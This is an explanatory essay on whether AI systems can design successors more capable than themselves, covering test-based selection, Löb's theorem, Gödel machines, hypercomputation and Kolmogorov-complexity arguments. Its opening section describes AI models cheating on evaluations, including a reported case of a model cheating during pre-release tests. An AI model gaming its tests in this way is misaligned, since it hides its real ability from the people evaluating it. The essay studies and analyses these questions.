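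Suppose a test has 100 programming problems, and candidates can find the answers on the computer. One candidate in 10,000 can solve all the problems, while one in 1,000 has learned to copy the answers. If the designer tries 100 candidates, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them cheats, so the best score probably belongs to an honest candidate that solved some of the problems. If the designer tries 10,000, they should expect ten cheats and one genuine solver, all with perfect scores. Picking one of these eleven at random will select a cheat about 91% of the time.

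The same test chose fairly well among 100 candidates and terribly among 10,000. Cheating was easier than solving the problems, so the larger search mostly found candidates that cheated. If the designer builds each successor from the last winner, scores could rise at every step while real ability stays the same.

Real models sometimes cheat on tests. The evaluation organization METR's *Progress Report* (2025) notes that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning "detected many cases of the model cheating" during tests before its release. Designers can hide the answers, write new problems and inspect how a candidate got its score, but a more capable candidate may find tricks they haven't thought of. Chess and formal proof are much safer tests because checkmate and a valid proof are what the designer wants. To cheat there, a program would have to exploit a bug in the referee or a mistake in the statement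 of the theorem, so it helps to run several independent checkers.

A score can also mislead without any cheating. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that people find easy, in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but got a whole family right only 85.8% of the time on average. A model with an independent 4% chance of failing each prompt would do about as well, since 0.96⁴ is about 0.85. A successor that does better on single questions could still be too unreliable for work with hundreds of steps.

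### Work without a quick verdict

The disagreement about how far this can go is mostly about open-ended work, such as choosing a research direction or a company's strategy, where success is hard to define and may take years to judge. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

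Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 of model use for each paper. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results as they would conference submissions. The agents handled all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored only 2 and 1 out of 6. They had tested their ideas on small datasets, many of them made up for the purpose, and drew conclusions the evidence didn't support. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget unspent. When a second model tried one of the questions, it made nearly all the same mistakes.

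Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Blind grading can be unreliable too. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. More reviews can average out random disagreement like this. But if reviewers all prefer confident writing to careful work, more reviews won't help, and a system trained to please them will learn to write confidently.

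METR's latest measurements also show models performing worse on tasks that require judgment. METR rates tasks by how long they take people, and its original results showed that the length of task leading models can complete was doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this work in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks included designing evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

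Benchmark trends may also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

On the other side, the writer Benjamin Todd argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that critics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. One of his examples is a benchmark that compares how models and experts score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic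 legal tasks, GPT-5.4 could not complete any in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd also cites progress at choosing efficient experiments, measured by the TasteVal benchmark.

These two views can both be true. If the length of verifiable tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, and the length of open-ended tasks doubles every eight, then after two years the first has grown 64-fold and the second eightfold. The gap has widened a great deal, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect, and AI has also become much better at open-ended work, as Todd would expect. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the second rate well. A widening gap would show only that AI will take longer to reach human level on open-ended tasks, not that it will stop short of it.

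Todd's evidence is less useful for judging models that surpass humans. A benchmark that rewards agreement with human experts can show that a model has caught up with them, but a model that disagrees because its judgment is better loses points. In a New York Times quiz that Todd cites, readers preferred AI-generated text to passages by famous authors more than half the time. This is evidence of what readers enjoy in a short passage, which isn't the same as literary quality, and it is even weaker evidence of whether a model could plan a good novel.

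### From checkable domains to general intelligence

When results can be checked easily and exactly, a weaker judge does not limit a successor to human level. AI systems have already surpassed the best humans at chess and Go, and they have settled mathematical questions that people had tried and failed to answer. A designer who could not have found any of the proofs can still have good reason to trust them.

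Building an AI that is superhuman in general would require evaluators for much messier work. People can often recognize a good idea they could not have come up with, so human judgment should be useful for evaluating AIs somewhat more capable than people. An investor can also see whether a strategy made money without being able to devise one, and a laboratory can test a theory that none of its staff could have invented. These results don't depend on how clever the judge is, but they can be slow and noisy. If each round of improvement requires a five-year test, ten successive rounds would take at least fifty years.

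Todd suggests two ways around the delay. Skills that a model learns on verifiable tasks may carry over to others, just as GPT-4 could apply what it already knew when a weaker teacher showed it what to do. An AI system could also search for learning algorithms that need less feedback, which is probably a verifiable task because researchers can measure how quickly a new algorithm learns. If the system found a much better algorithm, its successors might learn strategy from the few verdicts available, as people do.

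Neither is certain to work. Skill at proving theorems may not make a model any better at deciding which theorems are worth proving, and an algorithm that learns faster on a benchmark may not learn faster from how company strategies turn out. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment could do the engineering but chose poor experiments, which suggests that skill transferred only partly, at least in those models. The case for general superhuman intelligence by this route is therefore weaker than the case for superhuman mathematics, but the weakness comes from a shortage of reliable verdicts, which would hold back a brilliant designer as well as a mediocre one.

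## Proofs that a machine cannot design a more intelligent one

Samuel Alexander, a mathematician at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, and Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, have each argued that mathematics rules out a machine designing a more intelligent one. Alexander relies on a theorem about what a designer can know about its product, and Bringsjord relies on one about which problems computers can solve. Both theorems are correct, so the arguments depend on whether the theorems apply to real designers and real AI systems. Complexity bounds on self-improving programs, which concern how much information a program can contain, are a separate matter.

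### Measuring intelligence with ordinals

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) considers agents that only produce mathematical truths. He compares such an agent to an intelligent system abandoned in an empty room with nothing to do but list theorems forever. The agents are mechanical, meaning a computer could list everything they know. They are also idealized, meaning everything they know is true and they know all its logical consequences.

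Alexander ranks these agents using ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers, and ω + 1 comes next. He represents ordinals by programs that print other programs. A program counts as an ordinal program if everything it prints is an ordinal program, and its ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints.

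| Program | What it prints | Its ordinal |
|---|---|---:|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | The program for 0 | 1 |
| Print('Print('End')') | The program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that keeps adding another "Print" | The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |
| A program that prints that loop | The program for ω | ω + 1 |

The first program qualifies because it prints nothing and so cannot break the rule. To get to ω, you have to notice the pattern in the first three rows and write a loop that continues it. You could then go on to ω + 2 and ω + 3 one at a time, or notice the new pattern and jump to ω·2, and later to ω². Alexander conjectures that each such jump takes more intelligence than the ones before.

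He therefore defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal whose programs the agent knows to be ordinal programs. An agent that recognizes only the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on has intelligence ω. Recognizing ordinal programs gets harder and harder, and no computer program can print all of them and nothing else.

Counting down through the ordinals always ends after finitely many steps, even though you can count up forever. The first step down from ω has to land on a finite number. If that number is a million, at most a million steps remain.

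### Why the designer ranks higher

Alexander says that agent A "totally endorses" agent B if A knows B's code and also knows that B is truthful, meaning that everything B knows is true. He proves that A is then more intelligent than B, provided that A knows the rule for what counts as an ordinal program:

1. A knows B's code, so A can write a program, R, that prints every program B knows to be an ordinal program.
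2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything R prints really is an ordinal program.
3. By the rule, A knows that R is an ordinal program too.
4. R's ordinal is the smallest one above all those that B recognizes, which is exactly B's intelligence.
5. A's intelligence is above every ordinal that A recognizes, including R's. So A is more intelligent than B.

For instance, if B recognizes only the finite ordinals, R prints all their programs and has the ordinal ω. A recognizes R, so A's intelligence is at least ω + 1.

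It follows that no agent can totally endorse itself, which the logician William Reinhardt had already shown in 1985. Nor can an endless chain of agents exist in which each totally endorses the next, because their intelligence would have to descend through the ordinals forever, which is impossible.

Alexander applies this to machines that design other machines. A designer presumably knows its successor's code, and if it wants the successor to be intelligent, it will also design the successor not to believe mathematical falsehoods. So the designer totally endorses the successor and must be more intelligent than it is. Alexander sees a forerunner of this argument in Kurt Gödel's 1951 remark that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". He concludes only that an intelligence explosion, "if not ruled out, is at least not a foregone conclusion".

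He offers the result about chains to readers who reject his measure of intelligence, since it doesn't mention intelligence. But it rules out only endless chains. It does not rule out a series of designers that reaches superhuman intelligence, on some other measure, after a hundred steps.

### What a real designer knows

The argument treats a designer that wants a truthful successor as if it knew the successor was truthful. Suppose a designer accepts only the basic axioms of arithmetic. It can still write a program that derives consequences from the standard axioms of set theory, which fit on a page. The designer can't prove that these axioms are even consistent. But if they lead to no false conclusions about ordinal programs, the new program will recognize far larger ordinals than its designer does, which makes it more intelligent by Alexander's measure. This doesn't contradict his theorem,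 because the designer doesn't know that its successor is truthful.

A designer in this position is making a bet, though it may have good reasons to do so. Mathematicians, for example, have used set theory for a century without finding a contradiction. Real AI developers are in a similar position, since tests give them evidence that a model is reliable but not the kind of knowledge the theorem requires.

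Knowing the code is also a much stronger condition for an idealized agent than for a person, because an idealized agent that knows B's code knows everything that logically follows from it, as if it had unlimited time to think. DeepMind's researchers knew AlphaGo Zero's code in the ordinary sense, but they couldn't work out what it would do. If a game lasts about 200 moves, its first three days of training took roughly 1.6 trillion search trials, which would take a person about 50,000 years at one trial a second.

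Alexander anticipates the objection that a successor may learn things after its designer has finished with it. He replies that at any given time it will have made only finitely many observations, so we could tell the designer those observations before comparing the two. This saves the theorem, but the designer-limit claim is about designers as they are when they build the successor, not after they have been told what it learned. A teacher who has also read everything her student has read may well know more than the student, but that doesn't show that she knew more before she did the reading. A successor can surpass its designer by learning from games, books or experiments that the designer never saw.

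The measure also ignores speed. A very simple program could print every theorem that follows from the axioms of set theory, in order of proof length. It would eventually reach the 250,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though long after the stars had burned out. By Alexander's measure, this program is at least as intelligent as any system that finds proofs from the same axioms quickly enough to be useful. Most people would call the second system more intelligent, and it's the kind they have in mind when they ask whether AI can surpass humans.

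Alexander doesn't claim to have captured everything about intelligence. He compares his measure to IQ, which psychologists find useful even though one person can be cleverer than another in some ways and less clever in others. To apply the measure to more realistic agents, he suggests ordering each one to state every fact it knows in a certain mathematical language, then cutting off all its senses. Some might refuse, fall silent, or lie, so we could assign ordinals only to those that obeyed. Even for these, the ranking would show what they could prove given unlimited time, not how well they would do research or run a company.

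### Designers who keep secrets

Alexander allows an exception for designers who work together. Suppose S and T each write half the code of a new system, U, without showing each other their halves. Neither knows all of U's code, so neither totally endorses it, and U could be more intelligent than both.

This reminded Alexander of the Knight-Darwin law in biology. In modern terms, the law is that no line of organisms can go on forever by asexual reproduction alone. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) argues that an idealized machine that creates a child by itself must be more intelligent than the child, so an endless line of descent would need some children with more than one parent.

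In practice, the exception covers nearly every modern AI system, because no single engineer knows all of its code and data. The exception helps less if we count the whole team as the designer. Once S and T pool what they know, they have all of U's code, and if they also know that U is truthful, the theorem applies to them as a pair. Secrecy would then let U surpass each of its makers but not both together. The other gaps in the argument matter more, because a team can risk adopting axioms it can't prove and set up training it can't follow, just as a single designer can.

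### Why a reasoner can't fully trust its own kind

Truthfulness is also a difficult condition because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem makes it hard for a designer to trust even a successor that reasons exactly as the designer does, only faster or with better search.

Let T be a consistent proof system strong enough for basic arithmetic. Anyone who trusts T accepts, for any statement P, that if T proves P, then P is true. Löb showed that T itself can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P.

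The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P", or □L → P. Gödel's method for constructing sentences about their own provability makes it possible to write one. Now assume that T proves □P → P:

1. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, because it can check the proof. Since L amounts to □L → P, T then proves P.
2. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □P.
3. Together with the assumption, this means that T proves □L → P, which is L.
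4. So T proves L, and by step 1 it proves P.

If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to saying that T never proves 0 = 1, in other words that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's famous result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. (Alexander's theorem doesn't depend on self-referential sentences like L. He deliberately left the usual symbols of arithmetic out of his agents' language to make this clear.)

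*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, applies this to machines that build their own successors. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove in T that the action will achieve its goal, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent could try to reason that the successor will only take actions it has proved will achieve the goal, so whatever the successor does will achieve the goal. But this requires inferring "it is true" from "T proves it", which can't be done within T in general. The agent could instead check each of the successor's possible actions in advance, but that would defeat the purpose of building a successor that can think of things the agent can't.

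The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. For example, an agent that uses T plus the assumption that T is reliable can trust a successor that uses only T. But that successor can trust only agents that use a still weaker system. An agent that starts with ten layers of such assumptions runs out after ten generations, much as Alexander's agents run out of ordinals. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were looking for "tiling" agents, which could approve successors like themselves indefinitely, as identical tiles can cover a floor.

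They found partial solutions, but it's easy to make an agent too trusting. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and fully trusts its future self to make sure it does. It can leave the job until tomorrow, then reason the same way tomorrow, and so may never press the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. Later work relaxed the requirement of certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own later probabilities. The procedure is far too slow to use, but it shows that self-trust without proof can be coherent.

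None of this prevents an agent from building a smarter successor. Löb's theorem limits what the agent can prove about its successor, so it is an obstacle only for an agent that refuses to act without a proof. Humans teach students and raise children without such a proof.

### From proofs to tests

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which requires a proof before it rewrites its own code. It starts with a program for solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code, what is known about its environment and what counts as success. When it finds a proof that a particular rewrite would lead to more success than continuing to search for a better one, it makes the change. The rewrite can affect any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

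Schmidhuber proved that each such change is optimal, even compared with waiting for other possible changes, so the machine can't get stuck by accepting a small improvement that prevents a larger one later. But this holds only if the axioms are true, and the machine must ignore every improvement that it can't prove to be one. Löb's theorem can also stop it from proving that it should replace itself with a machine that relies on the same axioms.

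In practice, hardly any useful claims about complex AI systems have known proofs. Nobody can write axioms about the law and its readers that would let us prove one language model will draft better contracts than another, though developers can compare the two models' contracts in an afternoon. A Gödel machine that required such a proof before changing itself would probably never change.

Schmidhuber also helped design a less demanding system, which he, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues described in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). It starts from a small amount of code and improves by building models of itself and its surroundings. They expected only its best effort, because its time and knowledge would always be limited. They also barred it from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, so that it couldn't remove the constraints its designers had set. Their prototype learned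 to take part in conversations with people by observing them. The later Darwin Gödel Machine drops proof altogether and relies on test scores.

Test scores give a much weaker guarantee than proofs. If a program passes 3,000 tests chosen at random, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one case in 1,000. We would need about three million passes in a row to be equally confident that it fails on fewer than one in a million. Even then, the result covers only cases like the ones tested.

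Small risks also add up over a series of successors. If each new version has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw that the tests miss, the chance that 100 versions in a row are free of such flaws is about 37%. Valid proofs would not accumulate risk in this way, though an error in the axioms would affect every version. A designer that gives up proof can therefore build a more capable successor more easily, but with less assurance that the successor still does what the designer wanted.

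### Bringsjord's classes of machine

Bringsjord's argument in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation* (2009) doesn't depend on what the designer knows. Bringsjord sorts machines into classes by the functions they can compute, where a function takes whole numbers as input and gives a whole number as output. For example, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute multiplication. Ordinary programs, neural networks and standard quantum computers can compute only the functions that Turing machines can. Quantum computers compute some of these much faster, but speed doesn't affect a machine's class.

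Most functions cannot be computed by any of these machines. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always answer correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about that program. A machine that could compute such functions would be a hypercomputer. As *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* explains, most proposed hypercomputers could solve the halting problem for Turing machines.

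In the Mind Matters News interview *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), Bringsjord used these classes to argue against the intelligence explosion. He called it a mathematical impossibility because "a machine at one level cannot create a machine at another level". This reasoning is sound for computer programs. If a Turing machine could write a program that solved the halting problem, another Turing machine could write that program, run it and report the answer, and so solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve.

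Bringsjord concludes that later machines could only be faster, and he thinks that speed has little to do with intelligence. We neither know nor care how long Aristotle took to invent logic, and working quickly doesn't make Picasso a better painter than Rembrandt. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello, 2012) adds an example from chess. If aliens arrived with hardware fast enough to analyse the game completely, Bringsjord and his co-authors would not be very impressed, because people already know that method.

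These examples work because the differences in speed are small or the method is trivial. Nobody would have called Aristotle clever if he had needed ten billion years to write his first page. Much of intelligence is finding good answers without going through all the possibilities. A machine's class does not measure this ability, since Babbage's Analytical Engine with unlimited storage would have belonged to the same class as the best AI models of 2026.

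### Being smarter without changing class

David Chalmers defends the argument for an intelligence explosion against Bringsjord in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He calls the class of Turing machines M2 and the class above it M3. He mainly argues that a more intelligent machine needn't belong to a higher class. If human minds are in M2, then so are the minds of mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, despite their huge differences in intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was near the upper limit of intelligence in M2.

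An argument about finite tables supports Chalmers here. A person can take in only a finite amount of information in a lifetime, so they could only ever have to respond to finitely many situations. A table could list each situation with the person's response. A Turing machine can store any finite table, so it could respond just as the person would, or it could store a table with a better response in every row. Therefore, for any given human, some program in M2 outperforms them at everything they could do in a lifetime, whatever class the human mind belongs to. This shows that such a machine wouldn't have to leave M2, but not that anyone can build it, because the table would be too large for the universe and nobody knows what to put in it.

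Bringsjord also holds that human minds are hypercomputers, and argues that if so, AI restricted to M2 could never match them. Chalmers sees little reason to believe that minds are hypercomputers, and thinks arguments from Gödel's theorem, like those of John Lucas and Roger Penrose, fail. He adds that if human brains did hypercompute, they would have to use some natural process that computers can't imitate, and engineers might then use the same process in an artificial system. Even a machine in M2 might build such a system, because Bringsjord's theorem covers only machines that work with digital inputs and outputs. A robot that could carry out experiments and assemble equipment might build a hypercomputer out of physical materials.

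The sceptic faces a dilemma. If nature allows hypercomputation, machines may be able to exploit it. If it doesn't, as *Practical intractability* (2012) argues in a critique of the hypercomputation movement, human brains don't hypercompute either.

As part of his evidence that people hypercompute, Bringsjord cites mathematicians' reasoning about functions that no Turing machine can compute. But reasoning about a function is different from computing it. Mathematicians have proved that the halting problem is unsolvable, yet none of them can say for every program whether it will stop. The library of Lean, a proof checker that runs on ordinary computers, also contains a proof that the problem is unsolvable.

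His other evidence is a list of things machines could not do, and most of it is out of date. In the 2022 interview, he said that a machine had no chance of working out how many apples to add to three and five to reach the seventh prime number, or of turning one sentence into a coherent 500-word story. Language models now do both routinely. He also challenged AI to make meaningful contributions to mathematics, and its proof about invariant subspaces is one. These successes don't prove that human minds are Turing machines, but they remove much of the reason for thinking that human achievements require more than a Turing machine can do.

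Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, places the upper limit of human-level intelligence in the class Σ₂, which contains problems harder than the halting problem. He argues that exponential growth in computing power can't help with such problems, and so can't lead to superintelligence. No amount of ordinary computing will solve every problem in the class, but people can't solve them all either. A machine that solved more of them than people do, or solved them sooner, would already be superhuman at this kind of work.

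For a Turing machine, then, the obstacle to surpassing humans would have to be finding the right program with the time and information available. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) similarly concludes that, in the wider debate, many arguments that seem to be about what machines can't compute are actually about what they can't learn.

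## Whether a program can yield more than was put into it

Samuel's remark that nothing comes out of a machine "which has not been put in" has an exact mathematical counterpart in a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A million digits of π have low complexity, because a program of a few hundred bytes can calculate them. A million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences. Fewer than one such sequence in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself.

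If a program f turns an input x into an output f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant. To see why, take the shortest program that prints x and pass its output to the shortest version of f. Those two programs, with a little code to connect them, already describe f(x), so the shortest description can't be longer than that.

If an AI system writes its successor without using any outside information, the successor's complexity can exceed the system's by only a small constant. If a more intelligent program must also be more complex, this leaves little room for successors to become more intelligent. The Twitter user @atroyn argued on these grounds that recursive self-improvement is impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies to that argument.

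### How much a closed program can gain

Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, raised the same objection on a mailing list in June 2008. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) listed among the arguments against recursive self-improvement that a Turing machine can't output a machine more complex than itself. This is not quite true. McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes Peter de Blanc's counterexample, a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in its memory. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines have a complexity at or below any given level, so one of them must eventually produce a machine more complex than itself.

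The increases are tiny, since writing down the number n takes only about log₂ n bits. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports Mahoney's further argument that a closed self-improving program can't do much better. Mahoney considers a series of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in which each program outputs the next and each is better than the last at achieving a fixed goal. The complexity of the nth program then grows at most in proportion to log n.

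The reason is that "start with P₁ and take the next program n − 1 times" is a complete description of Pₙ. It contains only P₁, the number n and a fixed instruction, so

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + smaller terms

After a billion improvements, the gain is about 30 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. Yampolskiy infers that very little knowledge could be gained in practice.

That doesn't follow, because the bound limits how complex the programs become, not how well they achieve their goal. Suppose the goal is to print large numbers, and each program prints a number ten times as large as the previous program's. The thousandth program needs only about ten more bits than the first, but its output is 10⁹⁹⁹ times as large.

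Mahoney also meant the theorem to cover only a narrow class of systems. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which Mahoney explains that recursive self-improvement, as he understands it, may not use "external information not available at the start". He therefore excluded machine learning, human education and evolution. The theorem does not cover a language model that learns from books or a laboratory that learns from experiments.

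### Complex programs and clever ones

The argument against self-improvement depends on the premise that better programs are more complex, which has easy counterexamples. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines a program that predicts the path of a ball thrown on the Moon by storing a hundred data points and drawing straight lines between them. Another program uses the ball's initial position and velocity, the Moon's gravity and the formula for a parabola. The second program is shorter and makes better predictions. Adding several megabytes of false data to a program would also make it more complex without making it better.

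The premise would hold if the original system were already the shortest possible program for its level of performance and every better program were longer. But nobody has reason to think that a system written by people would be anywhere near that efficient. If it isn't, it could become both shorter and better.

Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* distinguishes complexity from intelligence. Random noise has the highest complexity, but absorbing random bits would make you more complex without making you any better at mathematics. A program of perhaps a few hundred bits, by contrast, might contain the laws of physics for a universe. If someone ran it for long enough, civilizations could evolve inside it and build machines far more intelligent than the programmer, yet the whole universe would still have a complexity of a few hundred bits.

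McCabe similarly points out that a billion identical PCs can do far more than one, but specifying "a billion copies of this" adds only about 30 bits to the description.

Another version of the objection doesn't rely on complexity. Yampolskiy suggests that if an agent can produce a more intelligent agent, it must already be as capable as the agent it produces, because producing it is a way of solving the same problems. Yudkowsky compares this to arguing that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. If we count everything a successor does as something its designer did, then it is true by definition that no designer can produce a more capable agent, but the successor may still do physics that its designer can't.

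### The description of a self-taught player

AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go by playing against itself, shows that a network can be highly skilled and still have low complexity, meaning that a short description is enough to specify it. Anyone with the rules of the game, the learning program, the starting value for the random number generator and the number of games to play could run the training again and get the same network, so these four items describe the network however good it becomes.

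Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put the rules of chess at a few hundred bytes, and the network of AlphaZero, the later program that also plays chess, at tens of millions of weights. With made-up but plausible figures for the rest, the comparison looks like this:

| Item | Size in bits |
|---|---:|
| Rules of the game (500 bytes) | 4,000 |
| Learning program (50,000 bytes) | 400,000 |
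| Random seed | 64 |
| Number of games (4.9 million) | 23 |
| **Whole description** | **404,087** |
| Trained network (30 million weights of 32 bits) | 960,000,000 |

The description is about 0.04% of the size of the network. Changing the number of games from 4.9 million to zero would shorten the description by at most 23 bits and produce a network that has learned nothing. Kolmogorov complexity therefore barely distinguishes a player that makes random moves from one that can beat every human.

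(In practice, a training run spread over many processors does not repeat exactly, so a full description would also have to record accidents of timing. Those would add a lot of bits but wouldn't make the program play any better.)

A perfect player may be simpler still, since a short program could play chess perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, however, so at a billion positions a second this would take more than 10²³ years. The trained network plays worse and has a longer description, but it can choose moves fast enough to play a real game.

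This also explains how Ashby's chess machine could learn from the results of its games. The rules of chess already determine those results, so the results add nothing to the machine's Kolmogorov complexity. But its designer knew the rules and could not work out all their consequences, and the games supplied some of them.

### Information for a reasoner with limited time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a fact counts as known if the program could deduce it after a trillion years. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers who have to finish sooner. Given some data X and a time limit T, consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, and choose the one that minimizes

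|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits needed to write down the data using the program. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure an observer can learn in the time available. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer.

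For example, suppose a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is flipped a million times. There is almost nothing to learn except the 90%, which a very short program can encode, so the epiplexity is tiny. Given that program, the flips still take about 469,000 bits to write down, which is the entropy.

On this measure, computation can create information. A cryptographic random number generator can turn a 256-bit secret key into a billion bits of output. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity because the generator and the key describe it completely. But if the generator is secure, as cryptographers believe some are, nobody without the key can predict its output in a reasonable time. Finzi and colleagues prove that such output has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

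Randomness alone wouldn't make anyone more intelligent, so the researchers also looked for learnable structure. They used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon learned everything there was to learn. They made no progress with rule 30, whose output was effectively random for them. With rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training and learned much more structure than with the other two. Each of the 256 possible rules takes eight bits to specify, so the differences came from what the computation produced.

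A learner can even pick up skills that the source of its data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, a model has to work it out from the clues. The author, though, may have chosen the murderer first and written the clues afterwards. In a similar experiment, the researchers generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and gave a model the table with parts missing. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the data never estimated anything. This counts against the idea that a model trained on human writing can learn only the thinking that went into that writing.

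The theory is less developed than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove, given a standard assumption in cryptography, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, a very slow rate. The evidence for larger amounts comes from training neural networks and estimating how much they absorbed. Epiplexity measures how much structure there is, not how useful it is, so a model could learn a great deal about rule 54 and still be very bad at law.

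### Bits from outside

Some facts can't be deduced, even with unlimited time. If you toss a coin and hide it, I can't work out how it landed, and I can't build a successor that can. A commenter on the LessWrong post accepts this as the true part of the complexity argument, but points out that an AI system usually has many other ways to improve. For instance, it can draw more conclusions from what it already knows, or read more.

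Real systems can also take in information from outside. Mahoney's 2008 list includes an estimate that human genes contain about 10⁷ bits relevant to the brain, and that an adult has learned about 10⁹. If so, about 99% of what an adult knows came from outside. McCabe thinks the theorem is moot for real devices because their inputs are so complex.

New bits of information can be slow and expensive to get, however. A clinical trial that either succeeds or fails yields a single bit, and it may cost millions of dollars and take five years. An AI system that works only from information it already has might therefore become superhuman at mathematics long before it does at medicine.

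### A limit that more computation cannot remove

One kind of ability requires complexity. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits before it. A program has learned a sequence if, from some point on, it always predicts correctly. Legg allows each program unlimited time and data.

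For any such predictor, there is a sequence it can never learn. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the digit it does not predict, so the predictor is wrong every time. This program is just the predictor with a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor able to learn *every* sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

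Together with Mahoney's bound, this limits closed self-improvement. A closed program that starts with a complexity of a million bits will have about 1,000,030 bits after a billion improvements. It will never be able to learn all sequences with a complexity of, for example, two million bits.

But a system doesn't need to learn every sequence to surpass humans, since the same construction defeats any human whose predictions a program can reproduce. Legg also shows that simple predictors can learn some sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros has a complexity of about a million bits, yet a predictor that always outputs 0 will be right about every bit after the first million. In practice, the important measure is how well a system predicts the sequences it actually encounters.

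### Learning from your own output

A closed system can get worse if it learns by imitating itself. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues used the term "model collapse" for what happens when each generation of a model learns from data that the previous generation produced. The model first loses rare cases, and later its output becomes more and more uniform.

Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one sentence in a thousand uses a certain idiom, and each generation learns from 1,000 sentences written by the last. The chance that none of the 1,000 contains the idiom is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a model that only copies the frequencies it sees will never use the idiom again. Common expressions last longer but eventually disappear too. Variety, measured as the chance that two random sentences differ, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation, where N is the number of sentences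 in the sample. With N = 100, about 37% of the original variety is left after 100 generations, and less than 1% after 500.

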